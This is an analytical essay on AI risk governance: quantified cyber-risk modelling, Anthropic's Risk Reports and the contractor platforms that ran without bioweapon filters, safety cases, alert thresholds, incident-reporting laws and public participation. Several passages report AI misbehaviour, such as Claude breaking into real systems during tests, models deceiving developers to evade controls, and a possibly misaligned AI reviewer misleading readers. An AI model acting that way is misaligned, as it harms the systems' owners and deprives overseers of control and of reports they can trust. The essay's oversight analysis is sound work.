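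The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, although a rejected applicant has little way of knowing that an employer used a tool. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations among them.

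The comptroller's findings suggest that some of the silence the students met came from employers breaking the law, which a more careful regulator could have found. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the recommendations. More inspections should catch employers who ignore the law, but they will do much less about employers who fall outside it because they give the software's score slightly less weight than the interview.

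## What would bring the categories closer to the harms?

AI companies have more freedom than New York's employers because they write their own definitions. They also assess their own projects, as developers and government agencies do, and seldom check whether their predictions were right. These are features of institutions, whatever they assess, so the record of impact assessment is a fair warning about what AI companies will do. An organisation with this much discretion will usually find its own project acceptable, even if its staff are honest.

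The accuracy figures from that record apply less well to AI. A safeguard that passed its test can get worse with time because attackers keep rewording requests until a filter fails, whereas a river doesn't adapt to a treatment plant. A dam also stands for decades after its assessment, while a company may replace a model before anyone could finish auditing it. And catastrophes are too rare for auditors to estimate the risk by counting them. Even if they found none in 300 model releases, they could easily miss a 0.5% risk per release of killing a million people.

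AI companies have some advantages too. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can take back a dam. It can also test the model again next month with better methods, and keep logs of what people asked and what the model did. Those logs give it far more information than most ecologists have about a river.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called the effectiveness of AI companies' frameworks uncertain. It found few outside assessments of whether companies comply, partly because most frameworks are recent and there are no standardised external audits. The frameworks also rarely state an acceptable level of risk as a number, though aviation and nuclear power do, and there is no established way to check a company's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. The report still considered the frameworks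 the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use.

Each of the main proposals for improvement would add some information that a capability threshold leaves out, but it would also create something new that a company could mistake for safety.

| Remedy | Information it restores | What could become the new proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified risk models | How many people attack, where they fail and how much damage they do | Experts' estimates |
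| Reports on overall risk | How people use a model and where its safeguards have gaps | A verbal rating such as "low" |
| Safety cases | The reasoning between a test result and a decision | A persuasive document |
| Earlier warning levels | Danger below the catastrophic level | A second threshold |
| Incident reporting | What actually went wrong | The number of incidents that fit a legal definition |
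| Participation by affected people | Harms that assessors wouldn't think of | The opinions of whoever takes part |

### Estimating the damage

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rated the companies' frameworks, has tried to connect test scores to expected harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), its researchers built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does.

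The inputs came from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit and fix flaws in real software. Experts estimated what a given score would mean for each part of an attack, and language models playing the role of experts added more estimates. The researchers recorded these as ranges and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damage.

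A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this adds:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks per group each year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage a year | $20 million | $48 million |

The success rate rises by 60%, but the damage more than doubles because the model also attracts new groups and lets all groups attack more often. A test score doesn't measure those last two effects.

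Suppose experts know each of the four inputs only to within a factor of two. If their errors are independent, the result is uncertain by roughly a factor of four in either direction, so the true figure could easily be $12 million or $190 million instead of the estimated $48 million. If the experts are too optimistic about all four inputs, the true figure could be 16 times the estimate.

The estimates are also hard to trust. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate in the laboratory trial with novices, but the trial found no such effect. Predicting from a benchmark score how the number of ransomware gangs will change seems even harder. Bengio and colleagues also point out that benchmarks stop being useful once most models get nearly everything right. The input to the risk model would then stay the same while the danger kept growing.

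Such a model can still help identify the main dangers even when its overall estimate deserves little trust, as happened with nuclear power. In 1975, a US government study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood the leak. The study had rated small leaks and human error as bigger dangers than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

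Cyber risk is a sensible place to start because attacks are common enough that researchers could compare the estimates with insurance claims and police records, whereas they would have almost nothing to compare epidemic estimates with.

### Reports on the whole risk

Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, assess how much catastrophic risk its models pose with their actual users and safeguards. For misalignment, the August report breaks the risk into the chance that something goes wrong, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the three parts.

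The most useful thing in the August report was its disclosure of a gap in safeguards, rather than any of its ratings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first activated the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, often not well enough to stop even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have alerted reviewers.

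Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, although nobody would have read a dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

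No capability threshold would have caught this, because the models had the same abilities whether or not the filters were on, and on paper they had the right protections. Anthropic also admitted that its February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and it raised that report's risk rating to "low" for that reason. This public correction is an improvement on environmental assessment, where assessors hardly ever returned to a prediction and corrected it in public.

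The August report is broad, but like Anthropic's policy, it has no core threat model for cyberattacks. thezvi was sceptical of Risk Reports at first and now thinks they reveal a lot, but he objects to Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. This would be stronger evidence if someone else had picked the eight after Anthropic built its defences. Anthropic prepared for the dangers on its own list, so its success with them doesn't show how it would handle one it hadn't listed.

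Outside review is the obvious check, and it has already found faults. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model, and it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

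The terms of review have varied. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August section on misalignment, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the section on automated research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to reveal whether redactions affected its findings, so readers can at least tell when something important is missing.

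Better terms won't fix the slow pace of reviews. The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, and METR's review of the research section came out on November 5, almost four months after that date. Anthropic kept developing new models in the meantime, so a review on that schedule can improve the next report but can't stop a release.

Someone also has to be able to demand a review. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request one and approve the reviewers. The trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). That makes them better placed than the company's own staff to hold it to account, but they had not used the power when the August report came out. Anthropic did have Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal documents and messages. The Next Web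 reports that the review called part of the section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic printed the criticism. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person can in 24 minutes. But if Mythos 5 were misaligned, it would have more reason to mislead readers about this section than about any other.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The writer starts with a claim, such as "this release will not meaningfully raise the chance of an epidemic", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. These might be that the model refuses dangerous questions, that an expert would need many hours to get past its filters, and that monitors will detect the attempt.

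Setting out the argument shows how much the conclusion depends on each part. If the conclusion needs all three claims, and each is independently 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three hold is 73%. If instead any one of the three safeguards is enough to stop an attack, and each independently fails 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. A table of test scores would look the same in both cases. But the safeguards may not fail independently, because one trick might defeat several at once.

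OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* already requires safety cases at its critical levels and allows them to be updated after release if incidents or other new information warrant it. Google's own governance bodies decide whether a case is good enough.

Older industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required operators to submit safety cases to a regulator that could reject them. No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since, though such disasters were rare before too.

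The British military had a much worse experience with safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards "open". The safety case looked like proof of safety but missed a fuel fire hazard that a careful analysis could have found.

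An AI company could make the same mistake, since it usually already wants to release the model when it starts writing the safety case. It would help to require the company to include the best argument against release, and to give someone outside the company the power to refuse permission, as the offshore regulator had. Even without an outside veto, a safety case is useful because critics can attack a particular step instead of arguing about whether the company is trustworthy.

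### Warnings below the critical level

A lab that sets a single high threshold treats all models below it alike. Google DeepMind partly fixed this in April 2026 by adding Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant" harm. That might well include a chemical or biological attack that kills 200 people, too few to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Google has no tracked levels yet for cyberattacks or manipulation.

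The new tracked levels carry lighter duties than the critical ones, but they determine which models get a closer look, because Google DeepMind automatically regards a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches neither kind of level.

Google's alert thresholds need to be far enough below its critical levels that a model won't pass both between assessments. Suppose a model's score rises by five points a month and Google runs its full assessment every three months. An alert 15 points below the critical level is just early enough. If the rate of progress doubles, a model slightly below the alert at one assessment could be about 15 points past the critical level by the next. To allow for this, Google can test more often or move the alert.

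Google can also move the alert the other way. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, its response may include updating the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the alert was badly placed, but it resembles what happened in British Columbia, where assessors found a reason to excuse every threshold a project was going to cross. As with Anthropic's thresholds, publishing results under both the old and new alerts would help outsiders judge the change.

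The tracked levels are so new that there is little evidence yet about their effects. There is better evidence that companies respond to warnings in general. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards after early warnings, or because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But damage that builds up across many companies can stay below these lower thresholds too.

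### Learning from what goes wrong

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then created a confidential system, run by NASA, for reporting near misses. AI companies build similar products and make similar mistakes, so they have much the same reason to share incidents.

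California and the European Union now require some reporting. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how companies can comply with it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Danger covered | *Catastrophic risk*: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving CBRN weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control | *Systemic risk*: a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, including through effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
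| What companies must report | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Death, serious harm to physical or mental health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment |
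| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The definitions lead to very different results. If a chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide, the company might have to report it in the EU but not in California. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would count in California only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception had happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Other companies need to hear about near misses, but much of the California definition excludes them.

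Enforcement is at an early stage. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models began on August 2, 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. That month, Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to assess the effects of such laws in detail.

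The laws have also given companies a reason to promise less. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, so a cautious lawyer will want few firm commitments in it. OpenAI keeps its practices that go beyond the two laws in its Preparedness Framework. Its separate document for regulators covers released models and, "in some cases", internal use where models might get around oversight. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that this framework is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company can't predict everything it will need to do, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 began with internal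 use.

Reporting works only if the company looks for incidents. After finding three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic believed it had searched all the relevant records, about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting records to share with METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

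The official count would have stayed at three if METR had not needed the records. A regulator can't tell from a low count alone whether a company is safe or didn't look very hard for incidents. Whoever writes the first account of an incident also has a lot of influence over what gets fixed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. A misconfiguration calls for a change to the test environment, while a misaligned goal calls for a change to the model.

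### Who defines the harm

All of these remedies let companies, experts or legislators decide what counts as harm. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by the research institute Data & Society, argues that people who would suffer the harms should help define the impacts that an assessment measures. Metcalf, Moss and their co-authors don't think a better list from experts would be enough, because experts can easily leave out harms that fall on other people. For example, women whose photographs were already circulating in fake sexual images might have warned xAI about Grok's image editing before a specialist in catastrophic risk thought of the problem.

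In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit working with OpenAI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans which risks from AI mattered most to them. One of their main concerns was overreliance on technology that people don't understand. Two years later, after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. The survey probably didn't cause that change, but it suggests that ordinary people can identify a harm before a company measures it.

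The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, designed a stronger version for the National Health Service in 2022. A developer that wanted access to a national collection of medical images would first have to discuss possible harms with patients and members of the public. A committee would then read the resulting assessment when deciding whether to grant access. This gives the patients' concerns some force because the developer needs the images, whereas most AI companies don't need a comparable resource from the people their models might harm.

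No study seems to show that participation reduced harm from an AI system, and the record of earlier public participation is discouraging. US agencies sometimes consulted the public about a project only after they had effectively made up their minds. Panels also tend to attract people with free time and strong opinions, and a company could treat a panel's approval as everyone's consent.

Participation suits some harms better than others. A panel of the public could say a lot about companion chatbots but little about which laboratory step stops most novices from growing a virus, and a company couldn't safely give the panel those details. The panel could still discuss how large a chance of an epidemic is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research. Virologists have no special authority on that question, and companies currently answer it themselves.
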